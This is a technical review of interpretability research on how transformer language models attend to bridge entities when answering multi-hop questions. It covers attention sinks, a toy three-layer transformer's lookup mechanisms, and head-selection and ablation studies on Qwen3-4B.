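AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen bridge scores higher than a randomly chosen other candidate, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, but it can be high even when the bridge isn't the top-scoring candidate. If five of 50 other candidates outrank the bridge on every question, the AUC is 0.90 and the bridge never comes first.

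In *Verification Without Sufficiency*, Kumar (2026) scored pairs of HotpotQA paragraphs by how well they jointly supported a statement derived from the question. The scores had an AUC of 0.811, but the highest-scoring pair was correct only 44.4% of the time.

### Sinks, markup and punctuation

Many attention heads give most of their weight to a few tokens, called attention sinks, almost regardless of the text. A special token at the start of the prompt is one example. Zhang and colleagues measured where seven heads of Qwen2.5 0.5B sent their attention on 100 HotpotQA examples. One head gave 96% to sinks, and three others gave them at least 74%. The other three gave at least 84% to the question. None gave more than 4% to the sentences annotated as supporting facts. Zhang and colleagues picked these heads from those whose attention counted most strongly against a sentence in their trained scoring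 formula, so the heads are not typical.

Attention sinks can hide a real signal when they are included in the average used for comparison. If a head gives 96% of its attention to sinks, the remaining 4% spread over 1,000 other tokens averages 0.00004 per token. A bridge token with a weight of 0.0004 would then have ten times the average for non-sink tokens, but less than half the average of 0.001 over all tokens.

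To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues divide the attention each sentence receives by the total the documents receive, which excludes the question, the instructions and special tokens. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* uses a similar correction to compare two versions of a prompt. It computes each document's share separately for every layer or head before taking the difference, so a change in the total attention to the documents doesn't look like a preference for one of them. However, if a head gives the documents only 1% of its attention, rescaling makes the differences within that 1% look as large as those of a head that gives them 90%.

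Markup can also attract attention. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, prompted models to restate a question with tags around the key facts. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 70B, the tags scored 5.61 and the facts inside them 2.79, while the same kinds of facts scored 3.34 in responses without tags. In the 405B model, the corresponding scores were 3.45, 1.85 and 2.26. The tags therefore seem to draw attention away from the words they enclose.

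The size of this effect is uncertain because the scores could be either means or totals over tokens. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula that takes the mean, but in their results table they describe the numbers as percentages of total attention and add them together. If the scores are totals, the tags may score higher partly because they take up more tokens than the facts.

Prompts for multi-hop questions often contain similar markers, such as document numbers and titles. Ignoring them could also be a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the tags' hidden states may hold information about the enclosed facts, and the same could be true of the full stop that drew attention in *HeadRank*. It makes more sense to report markup and punctuation separately from both the bridge and its baseline.

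### Frequent names

Common names can cause errors in any method that compares words. Song and colleagues give the example of a question about the paternal grandmother of Princess Augusta of Waldeck-Pyrmont. The bridge is her father, George II, Prince of Waldeck and Pyrmont, but an embedding-based search kept returning documents about King George II of Great Britain. They attribute this to how often "George II" and "Princess" occur. This single example concerns search, not attention, but the same ambiguity affects token scores. A program that adds up attention to every "George II" would count attention to the British king as attention to the bridge.

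An entity can also score highly because many documents mention it. Liu and colleagues adjust for this in their search method by weighting each mention of an entity in a passage by the inverse square root of the number of passages that mention it. An entity that appears in four passages gets half as much weight in each as an entity that appears in only one.

Liu and colleagues also tested directly whether their heads respond to an entity's name or to the text's description of the entity. They took 300 passages that mention both the described entity and another of the same type, and gave one of the two a made-up name. The made-up name ranked first in 25% of cases when it belonged to the described entity and in 3% when it belonged to the other. Familiarity can't explain the difference because the name was new to the model in both cases, and entity type can't explain it because both entities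 had the same type. Familiar names may still help, since the heads reached 59.0% with real names. But the 25% and 59.0% come from different sets of questions, and the edited set may be harder because every passage contains a second entity of the same type.

### Words shared with the question

Word matching alone could raise a model's attention to the bridge, as in the Oberoi Group question. Kumar measured how well word and topic matching by itself separates supporting paragraphs from distractors. The test used a small embedding model that compares the question with one paragraph at a time, so it can't combine facts from two paragraphs. On 543 HotpotQA bridge questions, the AUC was 0.927 for supporting paragraphs without the answer and 0.796 for those with it. On 157 comparison questions, which name both entities, the two AUCs were almost equal, at 0.969 and 0.972. The gap on bridge questions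 therefore seems to come from whether the question names the paragraph's subject.

Kumar calls the paragraph with the higher score the "bridge paragraph", which can be misread as the paragraph about the bridge entity. One example asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. Kumar's bridge paragraph is the one about the film, whose title is in the question. The bridge entity in the usual sense is the actress, Shirley Temple, and Jiang and Bansal label her as the bridge for the same question. Her biography belongs to the group with the lower score. The 0.927 therefore shows how strongly a question can match the first-hop document before any hop, and is not evidence of an elevated signal at the bridge.

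Even the lower AUC, 0.796, is far above chance, presumably because words such as "government position" fit the biography even though the question doesn't name Temple. An attention head that separated last-hop documents from distractors with an AUC of 0.80 would do no better than this embedding model, so embedding similarity is a fairer baseline than chance.

Liu and colleagues use such a baseline and also exclude every entity named in the question. They tested 304 MuSiQue bridges whose passages their search had not ranked in the top five. The selected heads ranked the bridge first in 55.3% of cases, compared with 34.2% for the better of two embedding methods. The kind of word matching an embedding model can do therefore explains only part of the result.

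Averaging over question types can hide the effect of overlap. Kumar's embedding model separated the paragraphs without the answer better by 0.271 on the compositional questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, but worse by 0.052 over all question types. Kumar attributes the reversal to comparison questions, but the gap for those was only 0.002. The bridge-comparison questions, which Kumar doesn't report separately, are a more likely cause. For example, when a question asks which of two films has the older director, the answer is one of the named films, so the directors' biographies count as paragraphs without the answer even though the question doesn't name the directors.

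### Choosing heads and examples after the fact

The model that Liu and colleagues studied most closely, Qwen3-4B, has 1,152 attention heads. If none of them were related to bridge entities, and a researcher tested each at the usual 5% significance level, about 58 would still pass by chance. Trying several layers, token positions and pooling methods creates more opportunities for chance results.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates the problem with a BERT model that had random weights. The experiment looked for correlations between the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews and whether each sentence was positive or negative. Some were nominally significant, although the model had learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. Correcting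 for the number of tests removes such findings, but it doesn't help when an effect is larger than chance but no larger than in a random network. The paper therefore also recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights.

Averaging over all heads avoids having to choose among them but can hide the signal. Zhang and colleagues shortened HotpotQA prompts to a tenth of their length and had another model answer them. That model scored 31.7 when they selected sentences by combining the raw attention directly, and 58.9 when they used trained weights for the heads. Selecting or weighting heads is therefore useful, but the heads that score highest on one sample do so partly by chance, so those scores will be too high.

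The remedy is to choose heads on one set of questions and measure them on another. Liu and colleagues selected eight heads on 600 automatically generated questions, without benchmark labels, and tested them on 400 others. Song and colleagues chose theirs with 2WikiMultiHopQA examples, then also tested the resulting search method on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Testing on several benchmarks helps check that the heads are not specific to one, but good search results don't show how much attention the bridge received.

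Random heads provide a second check, but they should come from the same layers as the selected heads. Liu and colleagues ablated eight random heads and measured the change in accuracy on MuSiQue questions that describe the bridge. Ablating heads drawn from any layer changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.7 points, while ablating heads drawn from the layers that contained the selected heads lowered it by 2.0 to 4.0 points. Using only the first group for comparison would have exaggerated how much the selected heads differ from other heads. The ranges come from only three random draws, whereas Kim and colleagues used 20 sets of random heads matched by layer.

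Example heatmaps have the same weakness. Song and colleagues illustrate their method with two heatmaps from one chosen head. These show that the pattern can occur, but measuring how often it occurs requires a count over questions chosen without regard to their heatmaps.

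## How a transformer looks up a bridge entity in its context

Large models have hundreds of attention heads, and it is hard to tell which ones look up the bridge entity. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a transformer with three layers and one head per layer, which is small enough for researchers to follow the whole lookup through the attention weights.

Each prompt contains five two-hop chains. Every entity is a single token from a vocabulary of 30, and entities are assigned to chains at random in each prompt, so the model can't memorise any facts. A fact is two tokens in a row, which Guo and colleagues call the parent and the child. The first fact of a chain always comes before the second, but facts from other chains can come between them. The prompt ends with a query token that repeats the starting entity of one chain, and the model has to predict that chain's final entity.

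With two chains and familiar names instead of arbitrary tokens, a prompt might look like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Princeps | John | Evangelii | Pius | John | Vatican | Pius | Castel | Princeps |
| Role | parent | child | parent | child | parent | child | parent | child | query |

"Castel" stands for Castel Gandolfo, where Pius XII died. The correct prediction is "Vatican". The bridge entity, "John", appears once as a child and once as a parent.

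### One hop per layer

After 10,000 training steps the model was almost always right. Guo and colleagues call the method it had learned the sequential query mechanism:

1. In the first layer, each child attends to the token just before it, its parent, and copies it. The hidden state of "John" at position 2 now also holds "Princeps", and the hidden state of "Vatican" also holds "John".
2. In the second layer, the query "Princeps" matches the copy of "Princeps" at position 2. The head therefore attends to "John" at that position and copies it to the query's position.
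3. In the third layer, the copied "John" matches the "John" held at position 6. The head attends to "Vatican", and the model predicts it.

This requires the hidden state at position 2 to keep "John" separate from the copied "Princeps". Guo and colleagues compared the value vectors, which carry the copied information, with the vectors that represent the tokens at the input. The cosine similarity between them was lower than the roughly 0.06 expected for two random 256-dimensional vectors, which suggests that the copied information is stored in different directions from the input tokens.

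The feedforward networks contribute almost nothing. When Guo and colleagues skipped all of them, accuracy barely changed at any stage of training.

Under this mechanism, the query should attend strongly to the bridge entity, "John", only at its first mention and only in the second layer. In the third layer, it should attend to "Vatican" instead. In the first layer, the second mention of "John" receives strong attention, but from "Vatican". This attention is unrelated to the question, since "Pius" receives the same from "Castel". Averaging the query's attention to "John" over both mentions and the last two layers can hide the peak, because only one of the four weights is close to 1 and their mean is about 0.25.

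### Guessing among the chains

The model learned this lookup abruptly. By about step 400, it had learned to predict the end of some chain, but it gave the five possible ends roughly equal probabilities. After about step 800, its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%.

Even to guess, the model must distinguish ends from bridges, since both appear as children. At this stage, each child in the second layer attends equally to all the parents before it, and in the third layer the query attends equally to all children. Each child raises the score of its own token and lowers the scores of the parents before it. Appearing as a child at position 2 raises the score of "John", but appearing as a parent at position 5 lowers it. "Vatican" and "Castel" are never parents, so their scores stay high.

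To check this, Guo and colleagues applied the output matrix to the value vectors of the end tokens in the third layer. At step 400, an end token raised its own score by 7.14 and lowered the scores of bridges earlier in the prompt by 1.55. It had almost no effect on bridges that came later, so the suppression depends on the prompt and isn't memorised. By step 2,000 the suppression had grown to 4.80, although the model no longer needed it to find the answer.

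The first layer's role at this stage is less clear. In their main account, Guo and colleagues say it already copies parents, but they describe the attention maps at step 400 as showing each token attending evenly to everything before it.

In the guessing stage, comparing the correct bridge's attention weight with the average over all tokens is misleading. With five chains, the query divides its attention among ten children, so each gets about 0.1. The query can attend to 22 tokens, including itself and a start marker, so the average weight is about 0.045. The correct bridge therefore gets 2.2 times the average even though the model is only guessing, but it gets no more attention than the bridges of the other four chains.

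### Why the change is abrupt

Guo and colleagues also reduced the sequential query mechanism to three adjustable numbers, one for each layer. Let

$$S(u,M)=\frac{e^u}{e^u+M}$$

be the attention weight on a token with score *u* when *M* other tokens have a score of 0. After substituting their definitions into one another, the three weights are

$$w_1=S(\alpha,N),\qquad w_2=S(\beta w_1,2N),\qquad w_3=S(\gamma w_1w_2,2N).$$

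Here $w_1$ measures how strongly children copy their parents, $w_2$ is the query's attention to the bridge, and $w_3$ is its attention to the end. The prompt has 2*N* positions. Training adjusts α, β and γ to reduce a loss that depends only on $w_3$.

The products explain why progress is slow at first. If *N* is 10 and all three parameters start at 0, then $w_1$ is about 0.09 and $w_2$ about 0.05, so raising γ by 1 increases the score in the third layer by only 0.004. Once the other two layers work, with $w_1$ and $w_2$ close to 1, the same change raises the score by nearly 1. In the simulation, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then fell suddenly as all three parameters rose together.

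Guo and colleagues conclude from this that random guessing causes the slow phase in the full transformer and that the sequential query causes the abrupt change. The simulation supports the second claim better than the first, because it shows that the sequential query alone can produce a sudden drop in loss. For the first claim, the simulation only omits guessing from a set of formulas. It doesn't test whether the slow phase disappears when the transformer is prevented from guessing.

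### A lookup without attention from the query to the bridge

A different mechanism, which Guo and colleagues call the double induction head, could give the same answers. They derive it from a construction by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of a token and copies what came after it.

The first layer works as before, so "Vatican" holds a copy of "John". In the second layer, "Vatican" uses this copy to find the first mention of "John" and takes the "Princeps" held there. In the third layer, the query "Princeps" matches the "Princeps" now held at "Vatican", and the model predicts "Vatican" without the query having to attend to "John".

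| Mechanism | Attention in the second layer | Attention in the third layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | each child to all earlier parents | query to all children |
| Sequential query | query to the first "John" | query to "Vatican" |
| Double induction head | "Vatican" to the first "John" | query to "Vatican" |

With a double induction head, attention to the bridge would be the same whichever chain the question was about, because "Vatican" comes before the query. A researcher who measured attention from the question to the bridge would find nothing unusual, even if the model always answered correctly.

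Reversing the two facts of a chain could help tell the mechanisms apart. A sequential query could work in either order, because the query comes after both facts. The double induction head would fail if the fact about Vatican came first, because the causal mask would prevent "Vatican" from attending to the later mention of "John". Guo and colleagues used the original order in all their prompts, so they did not test this.

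### How many layers a chain needs

The sequential query takes one layer to copy the parents and one for each hop, or *k* + 1 layers for *k* hops. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-head transformer can manage with

$$\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor+2$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. The trick is to double the length of the links. If every token already holds the entity two hops back, one more lookup reaches the entity four hops back.

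| Hops | Layers at one hop per layer | Layers with doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 16 | 17 | 6 |

Guo and colleagues describe their model as having learned the less efficient mechanism, which handles one hop per layer. But for two hops, this mechanism and doubling both need three layers, so their result doesn't show that training leads models to use one hop per layer when doubling would need fewer layers.

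Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on chains of up to 16 hops and found that each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could handle. Their six-layer model performed well at every length up to 16 hops. On 16-hop problems, some attention heads in its later layers followed links of two, three and eight hops. When they trained a six-layer model on only 1,000 examples, it solved three-hop problems one hop at a time, in layers four, five and six. The attention pattern therefore depends on the training data as well as the task.

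Some models combine the two approaches. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) studied a model that finds paths through a tree. The model's attention heads climb the tree one level per layer, and its early layers also solve several smaller problems in parallel.

Doubling may be close to the best possible, but Sanford and colleagues' proof relies on an unproven conjecture about parallel computing. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) studies a harder task, in which most steps also need a second input from the query. According to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), it seems to be unresolved whether the lower bound for that kind of task also holds for ordinary *k*-hop questions.

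*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single transformer layer cannot reliably compose two functions over *n* items if $H(d+1)p<n\log n$, where *H* is the number of heads, *d* the length of the vectors and *p* the number of bits per value. With one head, vectors of length 256 and 32-bit values, this rules out a single layer only above roughly 850 items, so it doesn't rule one out for the toy task, which has 30 tokens.

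A model with enough layers may still fail to learn the lookup. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) shows that, for a broad class of learning methods, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of hops. Training on short chains first and then on longer ones avoids this.

### Distracting chains in larger models

To see whether pretrained models also guess, Guo and colleagues wrote two-hop prompts about family relations, geography, biology and time zones. In one template, a species belongs to a genus and the genus belongs to a family, and the model has to name the species' family. The places and organisms had invented names, so the models had to rely on the prompt.

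Llama 2 7B could answer when the prompt contained only the relevant chain. One distracting chain cut the probability of the correct answer by about half, and with more distracting chains, the correct answer was little more likely than the end of any particular distracting chain. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results with one distracting chain. With several, they favoured the correct answer more than Llama 2 did, which Guo and colleagues interpret as a sign that these stronger models are closer to the abrupt change.

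Only one of the three models, Llama 2 7B, was fine-tuned, and brief training had a large effect on it. The training consisted of about four passes over 1,000 prompts, each with one distracting chain. Afterwards the model usually answered correctly even when a prompt had four distracting chains.

Guo and colleagues see this as evidence that fine-tuning taught the model the sequential query mechanism, which works for any number of chains. But the double induction head does too, and they measured only the model's predictions, not its attention, so their results are consistent with either mechanism.

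Newer small models can still fail on very short prompts. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters from scratch, most of them on a trillion tokens of text. The test prompts gave the birth years of three people, linked three more people to them with statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and asked when someone in the second group was born. Guessing among the three years would give 33.3% accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and every other model was within five points of chance.

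The models could retrieve a directly stated birth year from a short prompt at least 99.1% of the time, so the extra hop caused the difficulty. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the larger transformers' advantage. These prompts put the fact needed for the last hop first, the reverse of Guo and colleagues' order, so the difficulty occurs in both orders. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-hop examples early in pretraining, which fits how quickly Llama 2 improved.

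The most capable models no longer fail this way. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of Nobel laureates by year, and required an immediate answer. In each table, every row except the one needed was a distractor. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of four-hop questions.

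Repetition probably helps because the model reads the later copies of the tables after it has seen the question. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports much better results for GPT-6 Astra on tasks that require several sequential steps, including multi-hop lookup. The tests, from Ward, Gould and Woodruff's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, prevent models from writing out their reasoning before they answer.

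These successes show that transformers can follow a chain despite distractors, but not how they do it. Both models are closed, so outside researchers cannot check whether attention from the question peaks at the bridge entity.

### From one head to hundreds

In a larger model, several heads can carry out one hop together. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 12 layers of eight heads on short programs. A program might contain the lines "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q" among distractors, and the model had to give the value of z. They changed the 8 to another number and copied the resulting internal states into the original run, one position or head at a time, to see which ones changed the answer.

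Eight heads in five layers stood out, and one of them took part in two different hops. In many programs, the number moved forward through the lines that mention b and q before it reached the query, which differs from both of Guo and colleagues' mechanisms. This is possible because each value appears before the line that refers to it. Likewise, if a prompt puts John XXIII's biography before the passage on *Princeps Pastorum*, the mention of his name in that passage could carry "Vatican City" before the model reaches the question.

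This model also went through a guessing stage, in which it was about 56% accurate and favoured numbers from the first two lines. Its accuracy later exceeded 99.9%, but it kept a shortcut from that stage. When the answer was on the first line, an early layer often copied the number directly to the end of the prompt, bypassing the chain.

*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) found that some attention heads in language models support the correct reasoning while others suppress it, and that removing the suppressing heads could restore the right answer. A model could therefore answer wrongly even when one of its heads attends strongly to the correct bridge entity.

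Natural text makes the lookup harder. In the toy task, each parent has only one child, so finding "John" is enough to find "Vatican". A biography of John XXIII also gives his birthplace, offices and many dates, so the model has to pick out the place of death. The name of the letter and its author may be several words apart, so copying the previous token would not connect them. The question also describes the author instead of ending with just "Princeps". The heads that Liu and colleagues identified in Qwen3-4B respond to such descriptions, but that doesn't show that the rest of the lookup works as it does in the toy task.

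The toy also uses a single query token for both the end of the bridge's description and the answer position, which are separate in a real prompt. The toy therefore can't predict whether attention to John XXIII should peak at "Pastorum" or at the colon after "Answer".

Its distractors are also simpler, because the wrong chains share no entities with the right one. *CRiT-QA* (2026) offers a harder test in natural text. For each question, it builds as many distractor chains as hops, and each chain leaves the correct path at a different hop. Measuring attention on these prompts could show whether a model picks the wrong bridge or finds the right one and then fails at the next hop.

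## Attention from the question's words to the bridge entity

In Guo and colleagues' toy transformer, the query token finds the bridge by attending to it. *Read the Route* provides the most direct evidence that a pretrained model does something similar with ordinary text. Liu and colleagues measured how much each word of a question draws on each entity in the passages before it, using Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 36 layers of 32 attention heads. They wanted to improve document search, so the model reads the passages and the question but doesn't generate an answer.

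### The pointer score

For an attention head *h*, a question token *t* and an entity *e*, the measure is

$$\text{share}(e,t)=\frac{\lVert\sum_{j\in E}c_j\rVert}{\lVert\sum_{j\le t}c_j\rVert},\qquad\text{where } c_j=a_{t,j}\,W v_j.$$

The vector $c_j$ is what position *j* contributes to the head's output at *t*. It is the position's value vector $v_j$ multiplied by the head's output matrix $W$ and the attention weight $a_{t,j}$. *E* is the set of positions where the passages mention the entity, and the double bars denote vector length. The numerator is the size of the combined contribution from the entity's mentions, and the denominator is the size of the head's whole output.

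An attention weight leaves out the vectors, which can change the picture a lot. Suppose a head at "Pastorum" has the following weights, and that all the vectors point in the same direction (the numbers are invented):

| Source | Attention weight | Length of the converted vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the prompt | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Mentions of John XXIII | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
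| Mentions of Pius XII | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| All other tokens | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

John XXIII gets 20% of the attention but supplies 54% of the total (0.20 of 0.37), while the first token gets 70% of the attention and supplies 19%.

The example is realistic in this respect. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compared value vectors in five open models and found that the first token's vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than the others in the same head. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring the weighted vector instead of the weight, and applied this to BERT. Full stops, commas and separator tokens in BERT had large weights but contributed little, because their vectors tended to be short where their weights were high.

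But the shares are not true percentages, because vectors can cancel. If the first token's vector pointed the opposite way in the example, the head's total output would shrink to 0.23 and John XXIII's share would rise to 87%, even though nothing about his mentions had changed. With more cancellation, the share can exceed 100%. *Contribution Weights* (2026) found this kind of opposition between attention sinks and meaningful tokens in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

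This does not affect the order of the entities at any one question word, since they all have the same denominator. But Liu and colleagues take each entity's highest share over all the question's words, and that share can come from a word where the head's output nearly cancels, simply because the denominator there is small. They then standardise the result over the candidate entities and average it over the selected heads to get the entity's pointer score.

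### Choosing eight heads without benchmark labels

To select the heads, Liu and colleagues generated their own test questions, called probes. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, read each passage in the search collection and wrote one to three descriptions of every entity mentioned in it. Each description was based on a fact in the passage and left out the entity's name. For the passage on *Princeps Pastorum*, one description might be "the author of *Princeps Pastorum*". A probe consists of a question built around one description, the passage that description came from, and the nine most similar passages. The target is the described entity.

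Liu and colleagues scored all 1,152 heads on 600 probes and kept the eight that ranked the target highest on average, which they call addressing heads. All eight are in layers 18 to 22, the middle of the model.

The method needs no benchmark labels, but it relies on labels from a 27-billion-parameter model. It also selects heads separately for each benchmark's passages, which gives them an advantage over heads chosen on unrelated text. However, every probe targets an entity that a single passage describes, so the heads were not directly selected for success on questions with several bridges.

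Selecting heads in this way can show that a few of them track described entities, but it says nothing about attention in general.

### Where in the question each bridge scores highest

In their main test, Liu and colleagues used MuSiQue questions with three or four hops, mixed the supporting passages with others for a total of ten, and ranked every entity that the question does not name. All the bridges ranked in the top five for 79.8% of the three-hop questions, which have two bridges, and 75.6% of the four-hop questions, which have three. Individual bridges ranked in the top five in 85.0% to 89.8% of cases.

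Liu and colleagues give no chance level for these figures, but their other results allow a rough estimate. On the probes, random ordering would give a mean reciprocal rank of 0.169, which corresponds to about 22 candidates. With that many, two bridges would both land in the top five by chance about 4% of the time, and all three bridges would do so less than 1% of the time. The result is therefore far above chance, although the top five is a lenient standard.

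The failures also cluster, apparently because some questions are hard throughout. If the bridges succeeded or failed independently, all of them would make the top five in at most 77% of three-hop questions and 69% of four-hop questions. The four-hop figures are less certain than their decimals suggest, because the test set has only 127 such questions and the margin of error is about seven points either way.

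These conditions favour the model because every bridge is guaranteed to be in the prompt. By contrast, an ordinary embedding-based search put all the supporting passages in its top five results for only 38.9% of MuSiQue questions.

In the three-hop question "Where was the successor of the author of *Princeps Pastorum* born?", the first bridge is John XXIII, described by "the author of *Princeps Pastorum*". The second is his successor, Paul VI, whose description contains the first one, so only "the successor of" belongs to Paul VI alone. Liu and colleagues divided their questions this way and found that each bridge scored highest within its own words 2.2 to 2.7 times as often as the length of that part would predict.

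They also looked in the other direction, starting from the words and asking which entity scored highest there:

| Words that describe | Correct bridge ranks first | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| the second bridge of a three-hop question | 64.0% | 34.0% |
| the third bridge of a four-hop question | 53.5% | 23.0% |

Liu and colleagues don't define chance here. A random pick from about 22 candidates would be right about 5% of the time, so their chance level must be something else, presumably a more demanding comparison. Even so, the heads point to some other entity at these words in 36% and 46.5% of cases.

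The causal mask complicates the interpretation. In the example, "the successor of" comes before "the author of *Princeps Pastorum*", so at "successor" the model has not yet processed the words that identify whose successor is meant. A head may attend to Paul VI at that word because a passage says that he succeeded someone, and any other pope who succeeded someone would match equally well. The model's choice of Paul VI cannot depend on the first bridge until "Pastorum". If the question is instead worded "the *Princeps Pastorum* author's successor", the words for the second bridge come last and this problem disappears.

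Liu and colleagues do not report the two word orders separately, so their location result shows that different parts of a question point to different bridges, but not that the model works out the second bridge from the first. The model could produce much of this pattern by matching each relation to a passage separately, at least when few passages in the prompt fit the relation.

### The fall at the last token

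The scores look very different at the last token of the question. If the answer followed directly, this would be the answer position.

| In the top five candidates | Using every question word | Using the last token only |
|---|---|---|
| Second bridge, three-hop questions | 85.3% | 52.3% |
| Third bridge, four-hop questions | 85.0% | 36.2% |
| All bridges, three-hop questions | 79.8% | 42.3% |
| All bridges, four-hop questions | 75.6% | 16.5% |

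The first bridge loses only 9.7 points in three-hop questions and 11.8 in four-hop questions, so the fall is mostly in the later bridges. Taking a maximum over more words doesn't automatically produce this fall, because the other candidates get the same extra chances.

The low scores are hard to interpret because the later bridges might reach the last token in ways the pointer score does not measure, either through other heads or through the hidden states of the words that describe them. Kim and colleagues selected their heads for carrying an already identified bridge to the answer, and there is no reason to expect the addressing heads to do that too.

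The effect on search is also smaller than the table suggests. Liu and colleagues' search system uses the pointer scores to decide which entities to follow from one passage to the next. On MuSiQue, its top five results included 83.1% of the supporting passages, compared with 80.8% when it used scores from the last token only and 74.7% without the model's scores. Using only the last token hardly changed the share found for two-hop questions, but lowered it from 57.9% to 53.0% for four-hop questions.

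### What the heads need from earlier layers

The addressing heads don't find the bridge on their own. Liu and colleagues tested this by processing the question and the passages separately up to the selected heads, then letting the heads match the two as usual. Mean reciprocal rank fell sharply:

| How the model read the text | Probes | MuSiQue bridges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and passages together | 0.734 | 0.705 |
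| Each passage separately | 0.512 | 0.470 |
| Question separately | 0.482 | 0.440 |
| Both separately | 0.332 | 0.323 |
| Better of two embedding methods | 0.560 | 0.529 |
| Chance | 0.169 | 0.160 |

When the model reads the question without the passages, the same heads do worse than a plain embedding comparison. So by layer 18, the question's words must normally have picked up something from the passages that makes the match possible. Similarly, the toy transformer's second layer can find "John" only because the first layer has already copied "Princeps" to that position. In Qwen3-4B, this preparation happens somewhere in the first half of the model, but nobody has traced it for these questions. Some of the drop in performance may also arise because the heads receive combinations of hidden states that never occur in normal use.

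A second control tested whether the addressing heads rely on token position. Qwen3-4B uses rotary position encoding, which rotates each token's query and key vectors by an amount that depends on the token's position, so that attention can depend on the distance between tokens. Removing this rotation from the addressing heads lowered their mean reciprocal rank only from 0.734 to 0.728 on the probes and from 0.705 to 0.702 on MuSiQue, so the heads are not just attending to tokens at a particular distance.

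This does not remove all information about position from the model. The other heads kept their rotations, and the hidden states can carry information about text order from earlier layers. A more direct test of whether document order matters would be to shuffle the passages and check whether the same entity still ranks first.

### Ablating the addressing heads

The location results are correlations. To test whether the model depends on these heads, Liu and colleagues ablated them and had Qwen3-4B answer 304 two-hop MuSiQue questions. Each prompt contained the two supporting passages and four distractors. They asked each question in two versions, one that describes the bridge entity and one that names it.

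| Heads ablated | Accuracy, bridge described | Accuracy, bridge named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 62.5% |
| Eight addressing heads | 19.7% | 53.6% |
| Eight random heads, layers 18–22 | 36.1% to 38.1% | 59.5% to 61.2% |
| Eight random heads, any layer | 39.1% to 40.8% | 61.2% to 63.5% |

Accuracy halves when the question describes the bridge, falling by 20.4 points, and falls by 8.9 points when the question names it. The difference is 11.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 19.1), so the effect is unlikely to be zero, but its size is uncertain.

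The results on the named version are evidence against the simplest alternative, that these heads are just generally important for answering questions, but they don't rule it out completely. The described questions are harder to begin with, and the same amount of damage may lower scores more on a harder task. The comparison with random heads doesn't settle this, because removing those heads does much less damage overall. A closer control would be another set of heads whose removal also lowers the score on the named questions by about nine points.

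Even a named question such as "Where did John XXIII die?" describes the place of death without naming it. Heads that respond to descriptions would probably help to find that place too, which could explain why the named questions suffer at all. On this reading, the addressing heads find described entities in general, including bridge entities.

The most specific evidence comes from ablating the heads only at the words that describe the bridge. When Liu and colleagues did this, accuracy on the described questions fell to 27.0%, a drop about two-thirds as large as the one from the full ablation. Ablating the heads at an equal number of other tokens left accuracy at 37.2%. Random damage to a few positions therefore can't explain the drop, and the heads' output at the description matters for the answer.

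Even with nothing ablated, the model got about 60% of the described questions wrong with both supporting passages in the prompt. Liu and colleagues do not report pointer scores separately for right and wrong answers, so we don't know whether the heads failed to attend to the bridge when the model was wrong, or attended to it and the model still answered incorrectly. With all eight heads ablated, the model still got about a fifth of the questions right. It may have used other heads, its memory or a shortcut.

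### Whether the description then holds the bridge

Experiments on a simpler task suggest caution before concluding that the addressing heads copy "John XXIII" to "Pastorum" and that later layers read his name from there. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a related model, Qwen3-8B, to repeat a name from a short prompt, such as the name of a friend mentioned in the first sentence. They cut individual attention links by setting each link's weight to zero after the softmax, which leaves the other weights unchanged.

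First they stopped the words around the name from attending to it, but still let the answer position attend to it. Almost half the time, the model gave another form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell", instead of copying it exactly. With two of the five prompt templates, it often gave a wrong name or none. So attention from the surrounding words to the name affects the output.

He and colleagues then did the reverse, letting the surrounding words attend to the name but letting the answer position attend only to those words. If the words had stored the name, the model should have recovered it from them, but it almost never did. They conclude that the surrounding words mostly guide later attention towards the name instead of storing it. In the two templates with the most failures, cutting the first set of links also sharply reduced the answer position's own attention to the name, and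 restoring that attention fixed most of the answers.

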